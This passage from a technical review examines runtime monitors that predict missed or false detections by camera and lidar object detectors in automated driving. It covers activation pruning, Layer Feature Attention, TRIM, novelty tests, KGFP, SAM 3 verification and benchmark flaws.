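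The method learns from examples instead of using hand-written rules for two reasons. More than 28% of the missed objects were not heavily hidden or cut off by the image edge, were within 50 metres and were at least 25 pixels tall, so a rule based on these factors would not flag them. Different detectors also missed different objects in the same image.

On KITTI, the second network found 88.1% of the cars that an SSD detector missed, and 82% of its boxes were correct. Unlike the traffic-sign result, this recall covers every missed car in the test images. But SSD was trained on everyday photographs, while the second network was trained on KITTI. SSD missed 13,265 cars in 5,184 images, and a detector trained on driving images would probably have found many of them. The second network may therefore have acted largely as a better car detector, and a strong detector's misses would be harder to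 predict. Every test image also contained at least one missed car, so the test did not measure how often the second network gives false alarms when SSD has found every car.

The network kept some of its benefit on unfamiliar data. Adding its boxes to those from SSD raised F1 by 8.2 points on nuScenes and by 4.8 points on the GTA images from Ramanagopal and colleagues.

### Pruning weak activations

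Pooling discards the position of each activation. Yatbaz and colleagues instead gave their monitor the full grid from the backbone's last layer, after setting the weakest activations to zero. If a layer contains the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.3 and 3.0, pruning the weakest 60% leaves 0, 0, 0, 1.3 and 3.0. This pruning comes from work on recognising unfamiliar images, where weak activations can act as noise. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* describes the group's first test, in which processing the activations reduced the share of missed errors on BDD by 14%.

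The larger 2024 study compared pruned grids with the pooled statistics of Rahman and colleagues, and neither was consistently better. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, the pruned grids missed 10.7% of the error frames on BDD and the pooled statistics missed 19.8%, but the pooled statistics had the higher AUROC (0.837 against 0.810). On KITTI with the same detector, the pruned grids missed more, 49.0% against 31.6%. The pruned grids did best with YOLOv8 on KITTI, where they had an AUROC of 0.920 and missed 8.3% of the errors.

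The share of missed errors was also unstable. When Yatbaz and colleagues varied the pruning between 70% and 90% for FCOS on BDD, the share ranged from 11% to 35%, while AUROC stayed between 0.797 and 0.810.

Such monitors fail on some frames. In one street scene, Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist and a pedestrian in poor light, along with another pedestrian. In another, FCOS and YOLOv8 each missed a distant person near objects they had detected. The monitor gave no warning in either scene. Conditions that make a person hard to detect can also weaken the activations the monitor relies on.

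### Layer Feature Attention

The detector's last layer may not be the best one for predicting missed objects. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines four layers using Layer Feature Attention, which learns how much weight to give each one. The paper uses detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, whose four stages have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels.

1. Average each channel over the whole image. This gives four lists of numbers, one per stage.
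2. Convert the four lists to the same length with learned weights.
3. Add a fifth list, called the classification token, which collects information from the others. The network computes a relevance score for each stage and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Mix the stages according to these weights, and pass the result to a small classifier that predicts "error" or "no error".

The conversion in step 3 is a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum. If the four stages scored 0, 2, 1 and 1, their weights would be 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20. (The token also gives some weight to itself, which this example leaves out.)

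Keser and Knoll marked a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one vehicle or person. The table compares their method with a monitor that used only the last layer. "Missed" in the table is the share of error frames that got no warning.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, four layers | Missed, last layer | Missed, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
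| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD, DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

Layer Feature Attention had the highest AUROC in all four settings. On BDD its lead was small, because another baseline scored 0.798 with DETR and 0.701 with Faster R-CNN. Keser and Knoll describe that baseline as using confidence scores, but they cite the paper by Rahman and colleagues, whose method pools activations, so it is unclear which of the two methods they tested. The 3.1% in the last row came with false alarms, which the reported F1 score implies were about 31% of the warnings.

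Most of the improvement on KITTI with Faster R-CNN came from using several layers. A version that averaged the four converted lists had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the last layer and 0.842 for the full method. Keser and Knoll consider the full method's learned attention essential for reducing missed errors, because the full method missed 19.9% of errors and the averaging version missed 27.8%. But the full method may have missed fewer mainly because it warned more often. Both versions had an F1 of 0.70, which implies that 62% of the full method's warnings were correct, compared with 68% for the averaging version.

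The method is cheap to run. It has 1.8 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the last-layer monitor.

### How a monitor can rank better and miss more

On KITTI with DETR, Layer Feature Attention had the highest AUROC but missed 21% of the error frames, compared with 6% for the last-layer monitor. The two measures can disagree because AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks frames across all thresholds, while the share of missed errors depends on the one threshold in use.

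Suppose two monitors score the same four error frames and two error-free frames, and both warn above 0.5.

| | Error frames | Error-free frames | AUROC | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.45, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 of 4 |
| Monitor B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.65, 0.2 | 0.875 | 0 of 4 |

Monitor A scores every error frame higher than every error-free frame, but two of the four error frames fall below the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.35, it would catch all four without a false alarm. Monitor B catches all four at 0.5 but also gives one false alarm.

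The KITTI figures follow this pattern. The F1 scores imply that 98% of Layer Feature Attention's warnings were correct, compared with 96% for the last-layer monitor, so it warned less readily. A lower threshold would catch more errors, but Keser and Knoll do not report the false alarms it would cause, so it is unknown whether Layer Feature Attention would then beat the last-layer monitor. A monitor with a higher overall AUROC can still be worse in the range that matters for safety.

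Keser and Knoll offer a different explanation, that DETR was so accurate on KITTI that few error frames remained, but their own figures imply that most frames were error frames. The last-layer monitor caught 94% of errors, and 96% of its warnings were correct. If at most half of the frames had been error frames, it would have flagged at most 3.6% of the error-free frames. Its AUROC would then be at least 0.94 × 0.964, or about 0.91, but the paper reports 0.891.

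### TRIM and sequences of scans

A missed car far behind the vehicle is rarely dangerous, so later monitors for lidar detectors look only for misses nearby. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) uses an ellipse 50 metres long and 20 metres wide, shifted towards the front of the vehicle. It tests two ways of focusing the monitor on this area. The first ignores objects outside the ellipse when marking error frames, but still gives the monitor activations from the whole scan. The second also removes all lidar points outside the ellipse and runs a copy of the detector's early layers on the rest.

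Removing the points raised AUROC from 0.770 to 0.809 on nuScenes with the CenterPoint detector, but lowered it from 0.835 to 0.738 on KITTI with PointPillars. Removing them also requires running part of the detector twice.

TRIM, the lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues published in 2026, also uses information from earlier scans. A pedestrian gradually disappearing behind a van may change the activations over several frames. Storing full grids for a sequence would take a lot of memory, so TRIM keeps five statistics for each channel: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles.

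The best version uses activations from two blocks of CenterPoint's backbone, an early one with 128 channels and a middle one with 256, which gives 5 × (128 + 256) = 1,920 numbers per scan. A temporal convolutional network, which combines neighbouring time steps with learned weights, processes four scans covering 1.5 seconds. The network uses only present and past scans (it is causal), so it could run in a moving car.

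TRIM was trained on 22,507 nuScenes scans and tested on scans from other drives. A missed road user counted as an error only if it was in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the scan | 0.436 |
| The same score averaged over four scans | 0.423 |
| Distance to the 50 most similar error-free training scans | 0.617 |
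| Activation statistics, one scan | 0.686 |
| Activation statistics, four scans | 0.704 |

Scans with higher detector confidence tend to contain more missed objects, probably because busy scans have both more misses and higher top scores. Averaging over time did not correct this.

Using four scans raised the score by only 0.018. Repeating the training with different random starting points changed the results by only about 0.003, but this does not include the variation between drives, which seems to be larger. The same monitor scored 0.736 on the drives used to tune it, 0.032 more than on the test drives, a larger difference than the gain from using four scans.

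Adding more scans made little difference. In a version that read three parts of the detector, AUROC was 0.679 for one scan, 0.694 for two and 0.697 for eight. The researchers also trained this version to predict errors in later scans, and AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. Some of this performance may come from misses that continue from one scan to the next, since a monitor that detects a current miss will often be right about the next scan too.

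The choice of threshold matters here too. The four-scan monitor had a higher AUROC than the single-scan one, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught fewer of the error frames (66% against 73.5%). It also flagged fewer error-free frames (37% against 47%). The temporal network is fast enough, taking 0.16 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor. False alarms are a bigger problem, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining TRIM with other evidence instead of relying on it alone.

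### Which layers carry the signal

Most early monitors use only the last layer of the backbone. The camera and lidar results both suggest that this is a poor default, but they differ on which layers are better.

For cameras, Layer Feature Attention gave the first of the four stages almost no weight. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the second stage had the highest weight, at 0.50, and on BDD the third did, at 0.67. Keser and Knoll suggest that BDD's varied weather and lighting make the fine detail in early layers less reliable. An attention weight is only indirect evidence of a layer's value because it shows how one trained network combined its inputs. Testing each stage separately would give stronger evidence.

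Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) did test the layers separately for lidar, in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*. The table shows the AUROC for misses anywhere in the labelled area.

| Activations used | KITTI, PointPillars | nuScenes, CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Processed scan, before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Middle of the backbone | 0.837 | 0.933 |
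| Last layer of the backbone | 0.804 | 0.892 |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 |

The earliest activations were the best predictor of missed objects on KITTI and nearly the best on nuScenes. The researchers attribute this to the sparseness of lidar, which left fewer than 1% of the activations non-zero. A distant pedestrian may return only a few points, and their trace can disappear in later layers, which have a lower resolution. A camera image, by contrast, has a value at every pixel, so the first layers respond to edges and textures everywhere, most of which have nothing to do with a missed object.

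Pooling may explain part of the difference. The monitors in this table received grids that preserved positions, while Layer Feature Attention averages each channel over the whole image. Averaging probably harms early layers most, because a small local response barely changes the average of thousands of values. TRIM also pools its activations. Its early block alone had an AUROC of 0.661, its middle block 0.694, and the neck, which follows the backbone, 0.637. Adding the neck to the two blocks lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. The choice of layer therefore affected TRIM more than the number of scans did.

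Early layers also take longer to process because their grids are larger. On an ordinary processor, the monitor took 54 milliseconds with the processed scan and 5 milliseconds with the last layer. The combined version also took 5 milliseconds because it shrinks the larger grids first.

The score for predicting CenterPoint's misses on nuScenes is much higher here (0.933) than in the TRIM experiment (0.704), but the tasks differed. Here a miss anywhere around the car counted, and a match required an IoU above 0.7. A monitor can probably do well on this task by recognising busy scenes, where at least one miss is likely. A miss in a narrow corridor depends less on how busy the whole scene is.

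### A new detector or a new city

A trained monitor works only with the version of the detector it was trained on. After the detector is retrained, a given channel may respond to something quite different, so the patterns the monitor learned no longer apply, and the developer has to collect new activations and train the monitor again. A monitor that reads only the camera image, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, is unaffected by changes in the activations, but it also needs retraining because the new detector will miss different objects.

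Moving to a new city can worsen a monitor's performance just as much. Yatbaz and colleagues trained monitors for camera detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on another. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and BDD in the United States. The table gives the AUROC on the new dataset.

| Training and test data | Detector | Pooled statistics | Pruned grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, then KITTI | FCOS | 0.614 | 0.474 |
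| BDD, then KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.585 | 0.640 |
| BDD, then KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.673 | 0.535 |
| KITTI, then BDD | FCOS | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| KITTI, then BDD | Faster R-CNN | 0.657 | 0.433 |
| KITTI, then BDD | YOLOv8 | 0.525 | 0.516 |

All of these monitors scored at least 0.768 when the training and test images came from the same dataset. When the datasets differed, most of the monitors using pruned grids did no better than guessing. Those using pooled statistics kept a little of their predictive value, perhaps because a few simple numbers per channel give a monitor fewer dataset-specific details to memorise.

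Monitors can fail in opposite ways in a new place. Some flagged nearly every frame, which makes them useless but also makes the failure obvious. Another monitor, which used unpruned grids and was trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, missed more than 99.8% of the errors with both FCOS and Faster R-CNN. A driver would take the lack of warnings to mean that the detector was working.

Rahman and colleagues obtained better results with pooled statistics. Their monitors scored 0.825 and 0.856, depending on the backbone, when moved from KITTI to BDD, but only 0.587 and 0.696 when moved from BDD to KITTI. The KITTI-trained detectors themselves did very badly on BDD, with a mean average precision of at most 0.182. KITTI contains only daytime driving, so the monitor may have needed to do little more than separate night and rain from clear days. Features from the network trained to classify places reached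 0.837 in one of these tests, which supports this explanation.

A developer therefore needs labelled frames from a new city before using a monitor there, at least to measure how many errors the monitor misses and to reset its threshold. Without labels, the developer can check whether the new images resemble the training data, or compare the detector's features with those of a second network, as Zimmermann and colleagues do.

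## Testing for unfamiliar inputs and consulting a second model

Unlike monitors trained on a detector's activations, a novelty test doesn't need labelled examples of the detector's failures. It compares each new image with the detector's training images and warns if the difference is too large, on the assumption that detectors fail on unfamiliar input. Another option is to consult a second model, which may recognise things that the detector does not.

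### Three novelty tests

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted three novelty tests from image classification to the detector YOLOv8. All three use the detector's activations.

The nearest-neighbour test stores the pooled activations of every training image and scores a new image by its distance from the fifth-closest training image. If the five smallest distances are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.16, the image scores 0.16. An image of a snowstorm might score 0.6 if the training images show only clear days.

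ViM (virtual-logit matching) tests for combinations of activations that did not occur in training. Suppose two activations were always nearly equal in the training images, so that plotting them against each other gives points along a diagonal line. For a new image with activations of 4 and 2, the closest point on that line is (3, 3). The image's score is the distance between the two points, 1.41. An image with activations of 30 and 30 would score 0, however extreme those values are. The real test uses 100 directions instead of one line.

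The Gram test measures which channels respond together. For each pair of channels, it multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products. If one channel has the values 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and the other has 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The test records the lowest and highest sum for each pair in the training images and flags a new image whose sums fall outside these ranges.

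### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether these tests could find the COCO images in which YOLOv8 had missed at least one person. The tests did hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.525 for the Gram test, 0.533 for ViM and 0.543 for nearest neighbours. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so they contained little that was new, but the detector still missed 35.7% of the people in them. For example, someone half hidden behind a table is hard to detect, even though such a scene is not unusual in COCO.

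The assumption can also fail when an unfamiliar object produces familiar activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A test based on the distance between activations separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its activations for the two largely overlapped.

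Li and colleagues also found that only a few directions in the activations help identify a given kind of novelty. Keeping just those raised the AUROC of the distance test by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the test worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right ones without knowing what the system will encounter. These experiments used classifiers, but detectors also learn only what helps them with their own classes.

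### How KGFP combines two networks

Zimmermann and colleagues built Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP) to predict missed people directly. It combines YOLOv8's activations with the output of DINO, the general-purpose network trained on unlabelled images. Both networks stay frozen, and training changes only the layers that connect them.

1. Run YOLOv8 on labelled COCO images. Mark an image "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person and "safe" if it found everyone.
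2. Bring the detector's three activation grids to the same size, 80 by 80, let them exchange information, and add them together. Cut the result into 400 patches.
3. Run DINO on the same image. This gives 768 numbers that describe the whole scene, called an embedding.
4. Pass the patches through layers that combine them first with one another and then with DINO's embedding.
5. Reduce the patches to one list of 64 numbers and DINO's embedding to another.
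6. Treat the two lists as directions in a 64-dimensional space and measure the angle between them. Train the connecting layers to make this angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

During use, the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, which is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0, a right angle. KGFP accepts an image if the cosine is above 0.843, an angle below about 32.5 degrees, so it would accept an image that produced the first pair and reject one that produced the second.

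Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this design warns by default when the input makes no sense to the networks. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125, so a value above 0.843 would practically never occur by chance. But the networks' responses to a cartoon or a snowstorm are not random, so this argument does not guarantee a warning for unfamiliar images.

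### KGFP on ordinary photographs

KGFP identified unsafe COCO images with an AUROC of 0.929. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, YOLOv8 missed 15.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 35.7% in all images.

The 5% false positive rate is the monitor's false-alarm rate, the share of safe images that KGFP wrongly rejects. "False positive" could also mean an unsafe image wrongly accepted, but the paper's curve of person recall against the false positive rate rules that out. At a rate of 0%, recall equals the 64.3% that YOLOv8 achieves when every image is accepted. If a false positive were an unsafe image wrongly accepted, a rate of 0% would mean that no accepted image contained a missed person, and recall would be 100%.

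The rise in recall does not measure how many errors KGFP catches. Suppose a detector finds 4 of 10 people in a crowd and the only person in each of four other images. It has found 8 of 14 people. Rejecting the crowd image raises recall among the accepted images from 57% to 100%, but the detector has still missed six people. A gate that rejected every crowded image might therefore raise recall considerably. Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare KGFP with a simple count of detected people, and they do not report what share of the unsafe images it rejects at this threshold.

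KGFP was trained on the same images as YOLOv8, and its threshold was set on them too. The detector's errors on those images are not typical, so KGFP's false-alarm rate on new images may differ from 5%.

The comparison with the novelty tests is also uneven. KGFP was trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, while the novelty tests used only safe ones. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and provide two fairer comparisons that use the same labels as KGFP. A set of small classifiers using only DINO's embedding reached a recall of 69.1% among accepted images. A version of KGFP with an ordinary classifier in place of the angle reached 83.7%, only 0.8 points below the full method.

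Most of KGFP's advantage therefore comes from training on known failures using the detector's activations, and the angle adds little. DINO's contribution is less clear, because the paper does not test a version trained on the same labels with the detector's activations alone. Replacing DINO with other general-purpose networks changed recall by less than one point. Running a second large network on every image also takes considerable computing time, which the paper does not measure.

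### KGFP on altered images

Zimmermann and colleagues then tested KGFP on six sets of images in unfamiliar styles or conditions, without changing its threshold. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Images | All images accepted | Nearest neighbours | ViM | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.5 |
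| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 29.5 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.2 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 37.0 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Bad weather | 66.1 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| Average of the six altered sets | 29.1 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |

In the paper's own results, recall on the altered sets averaged 34.2%, which contradicts its conclusion that KGFP achieves 85% recall on novel images as well as ordinary ones. The average is low partly because YOLOv8 rarely recognises a tattoo of a person. But a monitor should reject images on which the detector does so badly, and in the tattoo images that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 missed 88% of the people.

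KGFP still ranked the altered images fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.803, but its threshold, set on ordinary photographs, seems to have been too lenient for them. Unfamiliarity was a more useful warning sign on the altered images than on ordinary photographs. The nearest-neighbour test improved from 0.543 on ordinary photographs to 0.689 on the altered sets, and a novelty test beat KGFP on two of the six altered sets.

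For a vehicle, the bad-weather set matters most. Recall there rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, about a quarter of the gain on ordinary photographs.

### Unknown objects with a known label

A novelty test can also check each box separately, to find objects from classes the detector never learned. A detector trained on horses but not on giraffes may box a giraffe and call it a horse. He, Wu and colleagues (*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, 2025) counted such boxes on two sets of about 1,000 images each. No image contained a known class, so every reported box was a false detection. One set showed objects similar to the known classes, and the other showed dissimilar ones.

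They compared two remedies. The first, a nearest-neighbour filter, rejects a box whose activations lie too far from those in the training data. The second retrains the detector on about 2,000 extra images of objects that resemble the known classes, treating everything in these images as background. The table gives the number of false boxes that remained.

| Detector's training data | Unknown objects | No remedy | Filter | Retraining | Both |
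|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD (driving) | Similar | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD (driving) | Dissimilar | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | Similar | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | Dissimilar | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

The filter removed more than half of the false boxes, and retraining removed 63% to 80%. Retraining lowered the BDD detector's mean average precision on known objects by about one point. Retraining is useful if a car brakes for pedestrians who aren't there. But it works by teaching the detector to ignore unfamiliar objects, which is dangerous if one is on the road. A count of false boxes doesn't measure this danger, because a detector that ignored every unknown object would get a perfect score.

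*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inserts artificial unknown objects into the training images and teaches the detector to box them as unknown. The quality of the labels for these objects mattered more than their number.

Filters also have trouble with unusual members of known classes. In tests by He and colleagues, the filter sometimes rated birds with rare shapes or colours as more unfamiliar than most of the unknown objects. Developers usually set a filter to accept 95% of the boxes on known objects. When those boxes include unusual examples, reaching 95% requires a more lenient threshold, which also lets more unknown objects through. When the researchers removed the unusual examples from the Pascal VOC test, the share of unknown objects that the nearest-neighbour filter accepted fell from 54% to 45%.

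### Unknown objects without a box

A filter can only examine objects that the detector has boxed. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, trained on BDD, on the usual test images of unknown objects. In one set, the detector drew no boxes in 59% of the images, so published scores for filters on that set cover only about 40% of its images.

The two standard measures are AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 is the share of boxes on unknown objects that a filter accepts when it accepts 95% of boxes on known objects. Neither measure counts objects that the detector fails to box. Suppose a test set has 100 unknown objects, of which the detector boxes 30 and misses 70. If the filter rejects 27 of the 30 boxes, it wrongly accepts only 10% of them. But the whole system has rejected 27% of the unknown objects as unknown, given 3% a known label, and missed 70%.

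Montoya and colleagues propose reporting the first two of these percentages, which they call unknown recall and normalised open-set error, alongside the usual measures. They found that detectors are more likely to box an unknown object when it resembles a known class, but also more likely to mistake it for that class.

Some methods were not designed to find objects the detector misses. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) discusses VOS, which trains a detector with artificial examples of unfamiliar activations so that any box the system accepts should contain a known object. VOS boxed 25% more unknown objects than an ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on BDD. However, it still left 54% of images without a box in the set where Montoya and colleagues found that the ordinary detector left 59% without one.

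### Faults in the benchmark

Most of this research uses the same test, in which Pascal VOC and BDD provide the known objects, and selected images from COCO and OpenImages provide the unknown ones. The unknown sets mistakenly include some objects from known classes. Using a detector trained on over 500 classes, He and colleagues found such objects in 104 of 1,852 OpenImages photographs. About 13% of the boxes that detectors reported on this set were on known objects, so a filter that correctly accepted them was scored as wrong. This raised FPR95 by 9.9 points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 points for BDD.

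The image sets meant to contain only known objects also contained unknown ones. About 17% of the BDD images and 9% of the Pascal VOC images had unlabeled unknown objects, such as penguins and camels. If a detector labels a camel as a horse and the filter correctly rejects that detection, the test counts the rejection as an error.

These faults make filters look worse than they are, but another fault makes them look better. The known and unknown objects come from different collections, so a filter can succeed by recognising the style of the photograph. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, tested this with boxes placed on empty background, where a filter should do no better than guessing. SAFE, a small network trained on the detector's activations, separated the background of known images from that of unknown ones almost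 as well as it separated the objects themselves. When they took the known objects from COCO, the same source as the unknown ones, SAFE's AUROC dropped by 28.4 points. It had scored 0.786 on the standard test, so the drop probably left it close to 0.5, the score for guessing.

### Comparing boxes of similar size

Lee and colleagues also found that the size of a box affects how unfamiliar its contents appear, even when the object is known. In their constructed example, small boxes on known objects have an average distance of 10 from the training data and large ones have 0, while unknown objects of either size lie 2 further out. A large unknown object, at a distance of 2, therefore appears far more familiar than a small known one at 10. Ranking all boxes together gives an AUROC of 0.71, but comparing each box only with others of the same size raises it to 0.92.

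Their method, PLUM, applies this idea to real detectors. It pools the backbone's last-layer activations inside a box and measures their distance to the average for each known class, keeping the smallest distance. It then ranks that distance against those of similarly sized reference boxes on known objects. Boxes that touch the edge of the image have their own reference groups, because they often show only part of an object. If only one of the 999 reference boxes in a group is at least as unfamiliar as the new box, the rank is 2/1,000, or 0.002. PLUM rejects boxes with a rank below 0.05.

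In one of the paper's examples, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the box a rank of 0.002 and rejected it, whereas it gave a real horse a rank of 0.92. However, PLUM accepted a zebra that looked like a horse.

With one ranking for all BDD boxes, the test wrongly rejected up to 36.6% of the known objects in one group and almost none in another. PLUM kept this false-alarm rate between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group. As with conformal prediction, the false-alarm limit is guaranteed only for exchangeable data. PLUM's reference boxes came from the detector's training images, so the limit may not hold exactly.

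The choice of layer mattered as much as the grouping. On Pascal VOC, PLUM's AUROC was 0.930 with the last backbone layer, 0.823 with the layers that follow it, and 0.602 with the first layer of the part that assigns classes. Lee and colleagues think this is because the later layers only recognise known classes and discard the rest, much as the classifier in the dog experiment did.

### Checking each box with SAM 3

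A second model can check a detector's box without measuring how far the box is from the training data. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3, a Meta model that finds all objects matching a short text description. The method works with any detector and needs no training.

1. Run the detector and list the classes it reports, for example "car" and "cow".
2. Give SAM 3 the image and each class name in turn.
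3. Accept a detector's box if SAM 3 returns a box for the same class with an IoU of at least 0.2 and a high enough score.
4. Mark every other box as unknown.

If the detector calls an elephant a cow, SAM 3 should find no cow at that position, and the method rejects the box.

Earlier verifiers use CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions. After additional training on a few examples, RUNA and UNI-OOD compare the contents of a box and its surroundings with the class name. RONIN, which needs no such training, uses an image generator to redraw the object as the reported class, then checks how closely the original, the redrawn version and the class name match.

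The table gives the AUROC for separating boxes on known objects from those on unknown ones. It includes PLUM, which uses no second model, for comparison. The PLUM result is for the same type of detector as the SAM 3 result. The figures come from different papers that did not all use the same images, so small differences mean little.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD, COCO | BDD, OpenImages |
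|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM | 0.907 | 0.951 | 0.930 | 0.958 |
| RONIN | 0.923 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.919 |
| RUNA | 0.925 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.968 |
| UNI-OOD | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.985 |
| SAM 3 | 0.975 | 0.946 | 0.985 | 0.984 |

SAM 3 did best on the COCO images. On OpenImages, some of its apparent errors were labelling faults. For example, the detector and SAM 3 both correctly found a bottle in one photograph from the unknown set.

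The benchmark is also too easy for this method, because known and unknown objects never appear in the same image. SAM 3's scores were highest when Görnhardt and colleagues ignored position and checked only whether the class appeared anywhere in the image. On a real street, that check would let a car in one lane confirm a false "car" box in another. They therefore ran a second test on COCO images that mix known and unknown objects. The method's AUROC was 0.941, and when set to accept 95% of the known objects, it accepted 16% of the unknown ones, compared with 51% for RONIN.

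SAM 3 was less reliable for small objects, with an AUROC of 0.908 compared with 0.983 for large ones. RONIN scored 0.511 on small objects, close to chance. SAM 3 also made mistakes about what class names mean. It accepted a pineapple as a potted plant and rejected a chair that looked more like an armchair.

The method can catch ordinary detector errors as well as unknown objects. At the 95% setting, it rejected 5% of the boxes in images of known objects. Görnhardt and colleagues examined the rejected boxes and found that nearly all had the wrong class or contained no object. Only 0.27% of all boxes in these images were correct boxes that SAM 3 had failed to confirm.

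The SAM 3 check can't catch missed objects, because SAM 3 only searches for classes the detector has reported. If the detector reports three cars but misses a pedestrian, SAM 3 doesn't search for pedestrians. In 37% to 76% of the images in the unknown sets, the detector reported nothing, so SAM 3 didn't search at all. A developer could have it search for pedestrians in every image, but Görnhardt and colleagues did not test this. The check took about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which is the whole interval between frames for a camera running at ten frames per second.

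### Looking for body parts

An earlier monitor used a second detector to find people the first one missed. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, trained the first detector to draw boxes around whole people and the second to draw boxes around eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and lower legs. The second detector can help because a person whose body is mostly hidden may still have a clearly visible head.

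The monitor compares the two outputs. If no person box covers enough of a body part, the monitor warns that the detector has missed someone. For example, if a box must cover at least half of a body part, a head with only 100 of its 400 pixels inside a person box triggers a warning. If a person box contains no body part, the monitor warns of a false detection. Unlike KGFP, this monitor also shows roughly where the missed person is.

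As a baseline, Schwaiger and colleagues replaced the body-part detector with a second detector for whole people. They also trained a single detector to find both people and parts. The table gives the share of COCO images with a missed person in which each monitor gave a warning.

| Detector design | Second person detector | Separate body-part detector | One detector for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 52% |
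| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 52% |

The second person detector added little because it mostly missed the same people as the first. Monitors that looked for body parts had different evidence to use, but they raised false alarms in 3% to 6% of the images without a missed person, compared with about 1% or less for the second person detector. They still did better on a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed people the monitor fails to flag.

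The check was much worse at catching false detections. With a separate body-part detector, it flagged 9% to 21% of the COCO images that contained one. Training one detector on both people and body parts reduced the number of images with a false detection by 36% to 46%.

The person detectors were weak because they were trained on only 13,483 images, and a stronger detector might miss fewer people who have a clearly visible body part. The COCO test also excluded people whose boxes covered less than 2,247 pixels, about 47 by 47, so it does not show whether the monitor would find a distant pedestrian.

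## Measuring what the monitor lets through

The share of errors a monitor misses depends on the test as well as the monitor. An evaluator decides what counts as an error, which labels to trust, how to split the data and where to set the warning threshold. Each choice can change a published score more than using a better monitor would.

### What counts as an error

Testing a monitor that scores whole frames requires a rule for which frames count as errors. Rahman and colleagues, who predicted failures from pooled activations, computed the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on each frame and marked the *k*% of frames with the lowest scores as failures. The evaluator therefore sets the share of failures in advance by choosing *k*, and a much better detector would have just as many.

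Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, used a fixed limit instead, counting a failure when the mAP over ten consecutive frames fell below 0.4. They chose a window of frames because tiny changes in viewpoint can make the score jump from one frame to the next, which would cause needless warnings.

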